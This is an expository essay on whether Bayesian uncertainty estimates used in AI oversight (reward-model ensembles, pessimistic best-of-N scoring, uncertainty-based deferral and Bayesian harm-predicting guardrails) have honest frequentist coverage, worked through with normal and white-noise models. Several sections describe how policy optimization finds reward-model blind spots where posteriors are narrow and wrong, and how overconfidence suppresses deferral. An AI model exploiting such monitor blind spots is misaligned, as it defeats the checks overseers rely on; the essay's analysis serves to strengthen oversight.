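# Do Bayesian Uncertainty Estimates Used in AI Oversight Have Honest Coverage?

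## What coverage means and where AI oversight relies on posterior uncertainty

Bayesian statistics uses probabilities to measure uncertainty about an unknown quantity and updates them with data. Before seeing the data, an analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the quantity's possible values. A model supplies the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data under each of those values. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to give the *posterior*, the updated distribution.

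Some methods for overseeing AI systems (checking what they do and restraining them where necessary) rely on a score or prediction where its posterior is narrow and hold back where it is wide. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large neural network, so the width often comes from a substitute, such as the disagreement among several models. Either way, the method protects people only if narrow posteriors tend to be right. A posterior can be narrow and wrong, and statisticians have several ways to describe how often this happens.

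### Credible sets and confidence sets

A 95% *credible set* holds 95% of the posterior probability given the observed data. *Coverage* is how often a set contains the true value when that value is held fixed and the set is rebuilt from each of many repeated datasets. A 95% *confidence set* has coverage of at least 95%, whatever the true value is. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of statement by what is random. In a confidence statement, the interval varies around a fixed parameter, while a credible statement takes the data and interval as fixed and lets the parameter vary under the posterior.

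*Honest coverage* is coverage in the worst case. Let $\Theta$ be the class of truths an analyst is prepared to face and $C(X)$ the set built from data $X$. For a stated level of $1-\gamma$, the definition that Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, use is

$$\inf_{\theta\in\Theta} P_\theta\big(\theta\in C(X)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\gamma .$$

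The infimum is the lowest coverage over the class, so the condition fails if coverage is too low for even one possible truth in the class. Honesty therefore always depends on the class, and it can be lost when the class is widened.

*Prior-averaged coverage* also lets the truth vary. To measure it, we repeatedly draw a truth from the prior, draw data from that truth, and count how often the set contains the truth. *Calibration* instead compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies over groups of cases. Suppose a monitor assigns a 5% probability of harm to each of 1,000 actions and 50 of them do harm. The monitor is perfectly calibrated on that group, even if all 50 were deletions of backups, where harm was certain and a 5% warning was useless. Neither property guarantees the other. Haußmann and colleagues point out that a model can have correct coverage at one level while its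 probabilities are off at others.

### One observation, worked through

The gap between these notions appears even in a very simple problem. One observation $X$ is normal with unknown mean $\theta$ and variance 1, and the prior for $\theta$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior is then normal with mean $X/2$ and variance $1/2$, by the textbook formulas that *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) derives for any number of observations. The 95% credible interval is $X/2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{1/2}$, or about $X/2 \pm 1.386$.

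Now hold $\theta$ fixed. The interval contains $\theta$ exactly when $X$ lies within 2.772 of $2\theta$, and $X$ itself scatters around $\theta$. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the coverage is

$$\Phi(\theta+2.772)-\Phi(\theta-2.772).$$

| True $\theta$ | Coverage of the 95% credible interval | Prior probability of a truth at least this far from 0 |
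|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 100% |
| 1 | 96% | 32% |
| 2 | 78% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 41% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 11% | 0.006% |

The coverage averaged over the prior is exactly 95%. Let $X=\theta+Z$, where $Z$ is the noise. The interval contains $\theta$ when $|Z-\theta|\le 2.772$. If $\theta$ is drawn from the prior, $Z-\theta$ has variance 2, so 2.772 is 1.96 standard deviations. The average coverage is 95% for any prior and likelihood, because each 95% credible set contains 95% of its posterior. Averaging over datasets therefore gives 95%, and this equals the coverage at each $\theta$ averaged over the prior. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* proves this as an average coverage theorem and notes that with several unknowns the average has to run over all of them.

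The interval is honest at the 95% level if the class is all $\theta$ between −1 and 1. Its worst-case coverage falls to 41% over −3 to 3, and to zero over the whole line. The familiar confidence interval $X\pm1.96$ covers 95% everywhere. The credible interval is 29% shorter because it uses the prior, but its coverage suffers when the prior is misleading. Szabó and colleagues had the same problem in a much larger model. A normal prior with variance 1 on one coordinate would have made coverage arbitrarily low as that coordinate's true value moved away from the prior's center, so they set the coordinate to zero.

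With a hundred observations instead of one, coverage at $\theta=4$ rises from 11% to 93%. More generally, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that credible and confidence sets come to agree as data accumulate, provided the model is correct and satisfies certain regularity conditions. But the theorem assumes a fixed number of parameters, and this agreement can fail when that number grows with the data.

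Credible intervals can also have good coverage when the true value is fixed. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) tested this by simulation for estimates that combine a few human labels with many machine-made ones. In 1,000 synthetic datasets, each with its own plausible true value, about 5% of the intervals missed that value. The researchers then took 20 of the missed values, held each one fixed and generated 1,000 new datasets for it. The intervals missed in 37 to 54 of each thousand, close to the 50 expected of a 95% interval. This is good evidence of coverage at those 20 values, but a search for the value with the worst coverage would have to include less plausible ones.

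### Whether Bayesians owe coverage

In 2011 the statistician D. A. S. Fraser asked in the title of an article whether a Bayes posterior is "just quick and dirty confidence", and largely answered yes. Robert (2011), in *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"*, objected that Fraser was judging the posterior by a guarantee Bayesians had never claimed. On this view, a credible interval is correct relative to the posterior it comes from, which is a different goal from succeeding with a guaranteed frequency. Once the actual data are in, how the interval would have performed on other data need not be a concern. The objection has some merit. Sosa and colleagues observe that for tomorrow's rain or a single horse race, it is natural to read a probability as a degree of belief and odd to imagine the event repeating endlessly.

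Exact coverage also does not guarantee that a procedure is informative. A procedure that returns the whole real line with probability 95% and the empty set otherwise has exact 95% coverage but conveys nothing about the parameter.

Wasserman (2011), in *Frasian Inference*, sided with Fraser and gave extreme cases of the divergence. In one, the standard Bayesian band for an unknown distribution function generally has worst-case coverage of zero, although a simple frequentist band is valid for every distribution. Wasserman had already written in *Comment on article by Gelman* (2008), "In science, coverage matters." A second *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"* (2011) left open whether the departure from coverage should concern anyone.

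Whether a 95% credible set is right 95% of the time depends on how the true parameter $\theta$ is generated. In *On the Uncertainty of the Bayesian Estimator* (2016), a dialogue between two imaginary statisticians, a goddess draws a new $\theta$ from the prior every morning, so a 95% credible set is right on 95% of days. If $\theta$ is fixed instead, a 99% set might be right only 1% of the time. In the small example above, the 95% interval covers $\theta=5$ in only 1.3% of datasets. *Bayesian Posteriors are Calibrated by Definition*, a blog post that favors Bayesian methods, acknowledges that the guarantee requires data that really came from the model. It adds that analysts almost never believe theirs did, so they should test their predictions on held-out data.

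One reason for an overseer to side with Fraser and Wasserman, whatever the philosophy, is that the overseer faces a single truth. An action either destroys the backups or it doesn't, and good average performance across other worlds that were likely under the prior doesn't help the people in this one. A Bayesian will answer that the prior *is* the uncertainty about which world this is. That is a fair answer when somebody chose the prior as a considered belief, but it is less convincing for a neural network, whose prior is often a default setting for millions of weights.

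The other reason is optimization. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an error in ordinary prediction is often just an error, but a *policy* (the part of a system that chooses actions) searches for the highest predicted return and so can find the model's blind spots.

Let $\theta$ now be the amount by which a score overstates an output's true quality, and let $X$ be one noisy audit of that output. When outputs follow the prior, 5% of the credible intervals miss $\theta$, and only about one output in 32,000 has a $\theta$ of 4 or more. Suppose training then moves the policy toward outputs with $\theta$ near 4. Now 89% of the intervals miss. Because the prior pulls the estimate toward zero, nearly all of these misses underestimate $\theta$, which is the dangerous direction.

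If the prior is right, selecting outputs by their audit results leaves the posterior valid, because it already takes those results into account. Coverage suffers when a search changes the distribution of true values, so that the prior no longer matches it. A Bayesian could in principle use a prior for the outputs the policy will produce after training, but that requires knowing in advance what the search will find. Extending this result from one normal observation to a trained language model is an inference, and only experiments on such models can show how large the effect is.

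### Reward models, ensembles and pessimism

The most studied setting for such a search is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns from their choices to give each response a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$,

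$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)}} .$$

If the first response scores 1 point higher than the second, people should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. A second stage adjusts the policy to produce responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original policy.

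The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice. Comparisons alone therefore can't fix the absolute level of a score, and any credible set for that level depends on the prior. The probability in the formula also doesn't measure how uncertain the scores are. An output of 50% may mean that people split evenly over two responses like those in the training data, or that the training data contained nothing like either one. Only the second is *epistemic* uncertainty, the kind that more data could remove. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) write in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that standard reward models, which output a single number, give no principled notion of uncertainty.

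The common workaround is to train an *ensemble* of several reward models for the same task, for instance from different random starting points, and use their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. If $r_m$ is the score from model $m$ of $M$ and $\bar r$ is the average, the disagreement is $\frac1M\sum_m (r_m-\bar r)^2$. This method doesn't guarantee that the true score lies within the spread, because models trained on the same comparisons can share the same mistake, which leaves their disagreement low even though they are wrong.

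*Pessimism* means choosing by the low end of the uncertainty range instead of the average. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies it to best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. The pessimistic score is $\hat r-\lambda\alpha$, where $\hat r$ is the learned reward, $\alpha$ is an uncertainty estimate and $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets how cautious the selection is. The method works if $\alpha$ is small on typical responses and large on atypical ones, so that the penalized score does not exceed the true reward. This is a coverage condition, because it means that a one-sided interval starting at the penalized score must contain the true reward on the responses that selection favours.

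Hahami and colleagues show that several rules for combining an ensemble's scores come from one expression, $-\beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$, where the average runs over the uncertain reward $r$ and $\beta$ is the weight on the drift penalty. The expression approaches the mean score as $\beta$ grows and the worst score as $\beta$ shrinks. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. Suppose three models score one response at 2, 2 and −1, and all three score another at 0.8. The first response wins by the mean, 1 to 0.8. It loses with $\beta=1$, which gives it a score close to 0, and it also loses by the worst score. If all three models had made the same error and scored the first response at 2, it would have won under every rule.

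### Three uses, and how far each has got

Penalized rewards are one use of posterior uncertainty in oversight, a research method with working implementations. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) cites a sizeable literature on ensembles, objectives built on lower confidence bounds, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and uses the variation in its output to estimate uncertainty. The paper's own method builds reward uncertainty into policy training.

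In deferral, a model that is unsure passes the decision to a human or a more capable system. The simplest version defers when an uncertainty estimate crosses a threshold. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compares this approach with models that learn when to defer during training, with clinical AI in mind. It finds the uncertainty-based approach promising but says its usefulness for deferral is understudied. *ReDAct* (2026) applies uncertainty-aware deferral to language-model agents.

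According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the best rule is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking, rather than whenever uncertainty is high. Suppose a mistake costs $100, the expert errs 4% of the time and asking costs $3. A model with a true error rate of 10% should defer, because its expected loss is $10 and the total for asking the expert is $7. If an overconfident posterior puts the model's error rate at 2%, its estimated loss is only $2, so it goes ahead without asking.

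*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a robot that can act, do nothing or defer to a human whose preferences it has had to learn. If the human sometimes errs and the robot has no uncertainty about those preferences, deferring is never optimal. Some uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferring to be optimal, though not sufficient. The theorem concerns only whether the robot has any uncertainty and doesn't address coverage, but we can reasonably infer that a posterior far too narrow would also push a robot away from deferring.

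The third use is in guardrails, where a separate model estimates the probability that an action or answer will cause harm, and the system blocks it if that probability is above a threshold. The most explicitly Bayesian design comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The design's central component is a predictor that learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, as described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the check with a question about making a toxin. The predictor gives the recipe a 55% chance of working. Before releasing that number, the system estimates how likely its release is to cause harm, compared with releasing nothing. That estimate is 30%, so the system instead returns a fixed symbol meaning "no prediction". The system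 compares the threshold with a single probability, already averaged over hypotheses, so a poor posterior would show up as a harm estimate that is too low rather than an interval that is too short.

This guardrail is still under development. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement of July 2, lists monitoring other companies' systems as an intended use and describes the safety case as a formal argument whose assumptions still need to be tested experimentally. Two weeks later, Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that the organization was still building the tool and had not settled on a product. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional piece from November 2026, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

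Among the large laboratories, Google DeepMind has written about the subject at length. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) name training and system-level measures, such as monitoring and access control, as two lines of defence against a misaligned model. They list uncertainty estimation, along with interpretability and safer design patterns, among the techniques that can strengthen these defences. They call this approach exploratory, but describe the company's tests for dangerous capabilities as something it already does.

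None of these documents identifies a deployed oversight system that acts on posterior uncertainty. Such systems may still exist, since a company can train against an ensemble of reward models without announcing it.

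## Checking the prior when the smoothness of the unknown function is fixed in advance

In the normal example, coverage was poor when the truth was far from the prior's center, but more observations largely fixed this. With $n$ observations, the prior shifts the posterior mean away from the true $\theta$ by $\theta/(n+1)$ on average, while the posterior standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt n$. The shift shrinks faster than the standard deviation, so its effect on coverage eventually becomes negligible. When the unknown is a whole function, the shift can stay as large as the posterior spread, or larger, however much data we collect.

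### Finitely many parameters

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends the favorable case to any model with a fixed number of parameters. Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Bayesian Statistics*, prove it for $n$ independent observations from a density $p_{\theta_0}$. Let $\hat\theta_n$ be the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value under which the observed data are most probable. Let $I_{\theta_0}$ be the Fisher information, which measures how sharply one observation separates $\theta_0$ from nearby values. Then

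$$\Big\|\,\Pi(\,\cdot\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)-N\big(\hat\theta_n,\tfrac1n I_{\theta_0}^{-1}\big)\Big\|_{TV}\to 0$$

in probability, where $\Pi(\cdot\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)$ is the posterior and the norm measures the largest disagreement between two distributions about the probability of any event.

The theorem requires that the data come from the model and that $\theta_0$ lie in the interior of the parameter set. Different parameters must give different distributions, the density must vary smoothly with the parameter, and the Fisher information must be continuous and invertible. The prior must have a bounded density that is continuous and positive near $\theta_0$. If the parameter set is unbounded, there must also be a test that distinguishes $\theta_0$ from distant values, with error probabilities that go to zero as the sample grows.

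Credible and confidence sets agree because the posterior's variance around $\hat\theta_n$ and the variance of $\hat\theta_n$ around $\theta_0$ over repeated datasets are both $I_{\theta_0}^{-1}/n$. The interval between the 2.5% and 97.5% posterior quantiles therefore approaches the usual confidence interval, and its coverage tends to 95%. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, stresses this match between the variances, which generally fails when the model is wrong.

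The theorem is weaker than a guarantee of honest coverage, because it holds the truth fixed as $n$ grows. In the normal example with $n=100$, coverage is still only about 2% when the truth is 40. Szabó and van der Vaart warn that the theorem also doesn't make every set with 95% posterior probability a confidence set. For example, we can cut a gap around zero much narrower than $1/\sqrt n$ out of the usual interval, then widen the ends slightly to restore the 95% posterior probability. This set never contains the truth if the truth is exactly zero.

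Bayesian credible sets and frequentist coverage can still agree to some extent when the number of parameters $p$ grows with the data. For linear regression with unknown noise variance, Yano and Kato (2018), in *On frequentist coverage errors of Bayesian credible sets in moderately high dimensions*, prove a Bernstein–von Mises result if $p^2(\log n)^3/n$ tends to zero, whereas earlier work needed $p^3/n$ to tend to zero. Their bound on the coverage error includes a term for how much the prior density varies near the truth, so the prior must be nearly flat over a region that widens as $p$ grows. Their results also require at least as many observations as parameters, and large neural networks often have more parameters than observations.

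### An unknown function in noise

The standard test case for priors on functions is the signal-in-white-noise model. Write the function as a sum of waves of increasing frequency and let $\theta_i$ be the size of the $i$-th wave. The data are

$$X_i=\theta_i+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}Z_i,\qquad i=1,2,\dots,$$

with independent standard normal $Z_i$. The number $n$ acts as a sample size, since averaging $n$ observations of unit variance leaves this much noise. Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors*, note that the model also serves as an idealized version of other problems, such as estimating a density.

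The high-frequency waves in a smooth function are small, so the prior makes the $\theta_i$ independent and normal with mean 0 and variance $i^{-1-2\alpha}$. A larger $\alpha$ means a smoother prior.

Each coordinate is now a copy of the one-observation problem. Precision is one over the variance, and precisions add: the observation contributes $n$ and the prior $i^{1+2\alpha}$. This gives

$$\mathbb E[\theta_i\mid X]=\frac{n}{n+i^{1+2\alpha}}\,X_i,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\theta_i\mid X)=\frac{1}{n+i^{1+2\alpha}} .$$

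The two contributions are equal at $i=N$, where $N=n^{1/(1+2\alpha)}$. The posterior mean nearly reproduces the observation when $i$ is well below $N$, and is close to zero whatever the observation when $i$ is well above $N$.

The squared spread of the posterior is the sum of these variances. About $N$ of them are near $1/n$ and contribute $N/n=n^{-2\alpha/(1+2\alpha)}$. Beyond $N$ the variances are close to $i^{-1-2\alpha}$ and add up to about $N^{-2\alpha}/(2\alpha)$, which is of the same order. The squared spread is therefore of order $n^{-2\alpha/(1+2\alpha)}$ and doesn't depend on the data.

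Now fix a truth with $\theta_i^2=i^{-1-2\beta}$, so that $\beta$ describes its smoothness. On average the posterior mean falls short of $\theta_i$ by the fraction $i^{1+2\alpha}/(n+i^{1+2\alpha})$, and the squared bias is

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{i^{1+2\alpha}}{n+i^{1+2\alpha}}\right)^2 i^{-1-2\beta}.$$

Beyond $N$ the fraction is near 1, and the terms add up to order $N^{-2\beta}$. Below $N$ the sum is roughly $n^{-2}\sum_{i\le N} i^{1+4\alpha-2\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $1+2\alpha$, its last terms dominate and it too has order $N^{-2\beta}$. The squared bias is then of order $n^{-2\beta/(1+2\alpha)}$, and

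$$\frac{\text{squared bias}}{\text{squared spread}}\ \asymp\ n^{\,2(\alpha-\beta)/(1+2\alpha)} ,$$

where $\asymp$ means equal up to constant factors.

A prior rougher than the truth ($\alpha<\beta$) *undersmooths*: the ratio goes to zero, and the posterior is wide enough to account for its bias. If the prior is smoother than the truth ($\alpha>\beta$), it *oversmooths*, and more data make the problem worse. The spread then shrinks faster than the bias, so the ratio grows without limit. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, it grows as $n^{2/5}$, which is 100 at $n=100{,}000$ if we ignore constants. Evaluating the sums gives about 39.

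The table compares three priors at $n=100{,}000$ when the truth is $\theta_i=i^{-3/2}$, which has $\beta=1$. The credible set is a ball around the posterior mean that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

| Prior smoothness $\alpha$ | Typical distance from posterior mean to truth | Radius of the 95% credible ball | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (rougher than the truth) | 0.050 | 0.073 | above 99.9% |
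| 1 (matched) | 0.024 | 0.027 | about 96% |
| 2 (smoother than the truth) | 0.064 | 0.013 | below 0.1% |

The smoothest prior, with $\alpha=2$, gives the smallest ball and the largest error. Its effect is easiest to see in a single coordinate. The true $\theta_{20}$ is 0.0112, and the noise in $X_{20}$ has standard deviation 0.0032, so the signal is visible in the data. But under this prior, the posterior mean is only 3% of the observation. The posterior for $\theta_{20}$ has a mean near 0.0003 and a standard deviation of 0.00055, so the true value is about 20 posterior standard deviations from the posterior mean.

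For a reward model, the analogous error would be a narrow region of responses that the prior smooths over and where the score goes sharply wrong. The posterior could then be tight where the score is misleading. This is an inference from the white-noise model, since nobody has established what smoothness a large network's prior implies for its reward function.

### What holds for a whole class of truths

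The table follows one truth, whereas Knapik and colleagues treat every truth of a given smoothness. Their class $S^\beta$ contains all sequences for which $\sum_i i^{2\beta}\theta_i^2$ is finite, and the square root of that sum is the norm. For the prior above, they prove the following about credible balls as $n$ grows:

- If $\alpha<\beta$, coverage tends to 1 uniformly over all truths with norm at most 1.
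- If $\alpha=\beta$, coverage tends to 1 for each fixed truth in the class. But for any number $c$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1, there are truths that change with $n$, with bounded norm, along which coverage tends to $c$.
- If $\alpha>\beta$, some fixed truth in the class has coverage tending to 0.

Only the rougher prior gives honest coverage here. With a matched prior every truth is safe eventually, but no sample size is large enough for all of them at once. The result for smoother priors concerns the worst case, and some truths do fine: if every $\theta_i$ is zero, there is no bias to cause trouble. (The truth in the table lies just outside $S^1$, so its 96% coverage under the matched prior doesn't contradict the second result.)

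The squared distance between a posterior draw and the posterior mean is a sum of many small independent terms, so it varies little relative to its size, and nearly all the posterior probability sits in a thin shell. For $\alpha=0.5$ in the table, the 95% ball is only about 4% wider than the 50% ball. The actual errors lie in another shell with a somewhat smaller radius, so almost all of them fall inside the 95% ball, and coverage climbs to 1 instead of settling at 95%. The ball is too wide only by a constant factor. An exact 95% confidence ball around the same center would have a radius of 0.053 instead of 0.073.

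An overseer usually wants one number, such as the score of one response, rather than the entire function, and the conservatism is milder for a single number. Knapik and colleagues show that for the less smooth linear summaries, which usually include the function's value at a point, coverage is strictly between 95% and 100% if the prior is rougher than before, with $\alpha$ below $\beta-\tfrac12$. For smooth summaries, such as an average of the function over a wide region, a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem holds and coverage tends to 95%, as long as the prior isn't too smooth.

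*Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018) reports the same split in another model, where the function is observed indirectly, with "disastrous" coverage for oversmoothing priors and coverage 1 for undersmoothing ones. In *Frequentist Coverage of Bayes Posteriors in Nonlinear Inverse Problems with Gaussian Priors*, Baek and Papagiannouli (2024) go beyond linear models and obtain conservative intervals for linear summaries even where no Bernstein–von Mises theorem holds. They too need assumptions about how smooth the true function is and how well the prior suits the likelihood.

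### Bad truths with prior probability one

The early literature was more pessimistic. Its best-known result comes from Cox (1993), *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression*, which studied noisy observations of a smooth function at $n$ evenly spaced points, with a Gaussian prior on the function. The true function was drawn from that same prior, so both the prior and the likelihood were correct. For almost every such function, the coverage of a 95% posterior region tends to exceed 95%, but it also falls below any given positive level at infinitely many sample sizes. This looks paradoxical because coverage averaged over the prior is still exactly 95% at every sample size.

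Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, made the mechanism visible in the white-noise model. Let $T_n$ be the squared distance between the truth and the posterior mean. Under the posterior,

$$T_n=C_n+\sqrt{D_n}\,Z_n ,$$

where $C_n$ is the squared spread. For a fixed truth $\theta$ and repeated datasets, Freedman shows that

$$T_n=C_n+\sqrt{F_n}\,U_n(\theta)+\sqrt{G_n}\,V_n .$$

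Here $V_n$ comes mostly from the noise, and $U_n(\theta)$ measures how far the squared bias for this truth lies above or below its average over the prior. $Z_n$, $U_n$ and $V_n$ are approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1, where for $U_n$ this holds when the truth is drawn from the prior. For large $n$, $F_n+G_n$ equals $D_n$ to leading order.

That last identity resolves the paradox. When we average over truths, both $U_n$ and $V_n$ vary, their variances sum to $D_n$, and coverage is 95%. If we instead fix one truth, $U_n(\theta)$ is a constant that shifts the error by the same amount in every dataset. With $\alpha=1$, Freedman's constants give a coverage of about $\Phi(1.71-0.28\,U_n)$, which is 96% for a truth with $U_n=0$, 99% for $U_n=-2$ and 87% for $U_n=2$. Coverage falls to 50% only when $U_n$ reaches about 6, which happens for roughly one truth in a billion at any given large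 $n$.

But $U_n(\theta)$ changes as $n$ grows, and Freedman proves that for almost every truth it eventually rises above any positive bound and falls below any negative one. At each sample size only a tiny minority of truths are badly covered, but that minority keeps changing, and almost every truth falls into it infinitely often.

These dips are little cause for concern in practice. Cox showed in the 1986 version of the work, *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Non-Parametric Regression*, that the largest swings grow like $\sqrt{\log\log n}$, which is 1.6 at $n=10^5$ and only 2.3 at $n=10^{100}$. Ghosal (2015), in *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*, adds that the mismatch disappears if the analyst raises the credible level toward 100% as data accumulate.

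Cox's result nevertheless came to be known as a proof that nonparametric credible sets have zero coverage. Knapik and colleagues describe it this way, although Cox's own statement, about infinitely many sample sizes, is weaker. They then argue that the result holds only when the prior oversmooths. A typical draw from a prior with smoothness $\alpha$ belongs to $S^\beta$ for every $\beta$ below $\alpha$ but not to $S^\alpha$, so the prior is very slightly smoother than its own draws. Cox had conjectured that the failure might persist for many truths smoother than the prior's draws. In the white-noise model, coverage tends to 1 for these truths, so the conjecture is wrong.

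Freedman's more serious warning concerns truths to which the prior gives probability zero. With prior variances $1/i^2$, meaning $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the expected squared error for a typical prior draw shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. If we keep the first million coefficients of any truth but make the rest decay more slowly, with squares proportional to $i^{-1-2\rho}$ for some small $\rho$, the expected squared error shrinks only like $n^{-\rho}$, while the posterior's spread still shrinks at the faster rate. This is oversmoothing with $\beta=\rho$. Such truths lie arbitrarily close to every other truth, and prior-averaged coverage gives them no weight.

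Freedman also found priors for which the ordinary agreement holds. If the prior variances fall exponentially, like $e^{-ai}$ for a positive constant $a$, the squared distance has nearly the same distribution under the posterior as over repeated datasets, for most truths drawn from that prior. This helps little if one is unsure of the prior, because when the truth has $\theta_i^2=i^{-1-2\beta}$, such a prior leaves a squared bias of order $(\log n)^{-2\beta}$ and a squared spread of order $(\log n)/n$, a far worse mismatch than any in the table. Freedman advised anyone who wants coverage in such problems that "frequentist coverage probabilities must be computed."

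### The price of a rough prior

Choosing a prior that is certainly too rough guards against oversmoothing but slows the posterior's convergence. Knapik and colleagues show that, with a prior of smoothness $\alpha$, the posterior converges to a truth of smoothness $\beta$ at the rate $n^{-\min(\alpha,\beta)/(1+2\alpha)}$. The best worst-case rate for any method is $n^{-\beta/(1+2\beta)}$, which the posterior reaches only when $\alpha=\beta$.

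For $\beta=1$, the matched prior gives a rate of $n^{-1/3}$, and the rougher prior with $\alpha=0.5$ gives $n^{-1/4}$. In the table, this made the credible ball 2.8 times as wide. Ignoring constants, the rougher prior would need $n^{4/3}$ observations to reach the accuracy that the matched prior achieves with $n$, or about 4.6 million instead of 100,000. A reward penalty proportional to this radius would be nearly three times as large, and an overseer who defers whenever the radius is large would defer more often. This is also an inference from the model.

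Slight undersmoothing causes a much smaller loss. With $\alpha=0.9$, it is about 15% at $n=100{,}000$, again ignoring constants, and coverage still tends to 1. Knapik and colleagues suggest such priors for this reason.

Another option is to keep a smooth prior but multiply every prior standard deviation by a factor $\tau_n$ that grows with $n$. For $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ the best factor is of order $n^{1/3}$, or about 46 at $n=100{,}000$. This restores the optimal rate but leaves the same gap in uniform coverage as a matched prior. A somewhat larger factor closes the gap. Scaling can make a smooth prior as rough as desired, but a rescaled rough prior attains the best rate only for truths with $\beta$ up to $1+2\alpha$.

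All of these choices depend on $\beta$. An analyst can't undersmooth slightly, or pick the right $\tau_n$, without knowing how smooth the truth is, and Szabó and colleagues point out that nobody knows this in practice. The data contain some evidence about the smoothness. In the example with $\alpha=2$, $X_{20}$ should be near zero under the prior and the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.0032, but the actual observation would typically be about 3.5 standard deviations from zero. Analysts therefore commonly use the data to choose $\alpha$.

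## Checking a prior whose smoothness is learned from the data

*Adaptive Bernstein-von Mises theorems in Gaussian white noise* (Ray, 2014) recommends letting the data choose a prior's smoothness unless the analyst is particularly confident that the prior already has the right smoothness.

### Two ways to learn it

*Empirical Bayes* picks the $\alpha$ under which the observed data are most probable. In the white-noise model, the prior and the noise together make $X_i$ normal with mean 0 and variance $i^{-1-2\alpha}+1/n$. Apart from terms that don't involve $\alpha$, the log-likelihood is

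$$\ell_n(\alpha)=-\frac12\sum_i\left(\log\big(1+n\,i^{-1-2\alpha}\big)-\frac{n^2X_i^2}{i^{1+2\alpha}+n}\right).$$

The analyst maximizes this between 0 and an upper limit $A$, then uses the maximizer $\hat\alpha$ in the posterior formulas as if it had been chosen in advance. In the earlier example with $n=100{,}000$, suppose $X_{20}$ equals the true value, 0.0112. Its density is then about 75 times as high under $\alpha=1$ as under $\alpha=2$, so this coordinate alone moves $\hat\alpha$ well away from 2.

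*Hierarchical Bayes* puts a prior on $\alpha$ as well. The result is an average of the posteriors for different $\alpha$, with more weight on the values that fit the data better. Choosing hierarchical Bayes over empirical Bayes makes little difference to coverage. In *Rejoinder to discussions of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*, Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015) prove the same coverage theorem for hierarchical Bayes that they had proved for empirical Bayes. They also point to a counterexample showing that coverage under hierarchical Bayes fails for some truths too.

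With empirical Bayes, the posterior converges to the true function at nearly the best possible rate over a wide range of smoothness levels, even though the true smoothness is unknown. A credible set that shrinks at the best rate across these levels is called an *adaptive set*. An overseer also needs the set to have honest coverage.

### Low's limit

In general, no confidence set can both have honest coverage and adapt to unknown smoothness. *On nonparametric confidence intervals* (Low, 1997) shows that if intervals for an unknown density have honest coverage, adapting to its smoothness cannot make them shrink at a faster rate than the best fixed-length interval for the whole class of densities.

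A calculation in the white-noise model shows why. Let $n=100{,}000$, and suppose we want to estimate the function's value at one point, allowing any slope up to 10. The function could be zero everywhere, or it could have a triangular spike at that point, 0.053 high and 0.011 wide. The spike is so narrow that its total signal is one standard deviation of the noise, so the probability of any event differs by at most 38 percentage points between the two functions.

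An honest 95% interval must contain 0.053 in 95% of datasets when the spike is present. It must therefore contain 0.053 in at least 57% of datasets when the spike is absent. It must also contain 0 in 95% of the datasets without the spike, so in at least 52% of them it contains both values and is at least 0.053 long. An analyst who knew the function was constant would need an interval only 0.012 long. As $n$ grows, the unavoidable length shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, even if the true function is flat.

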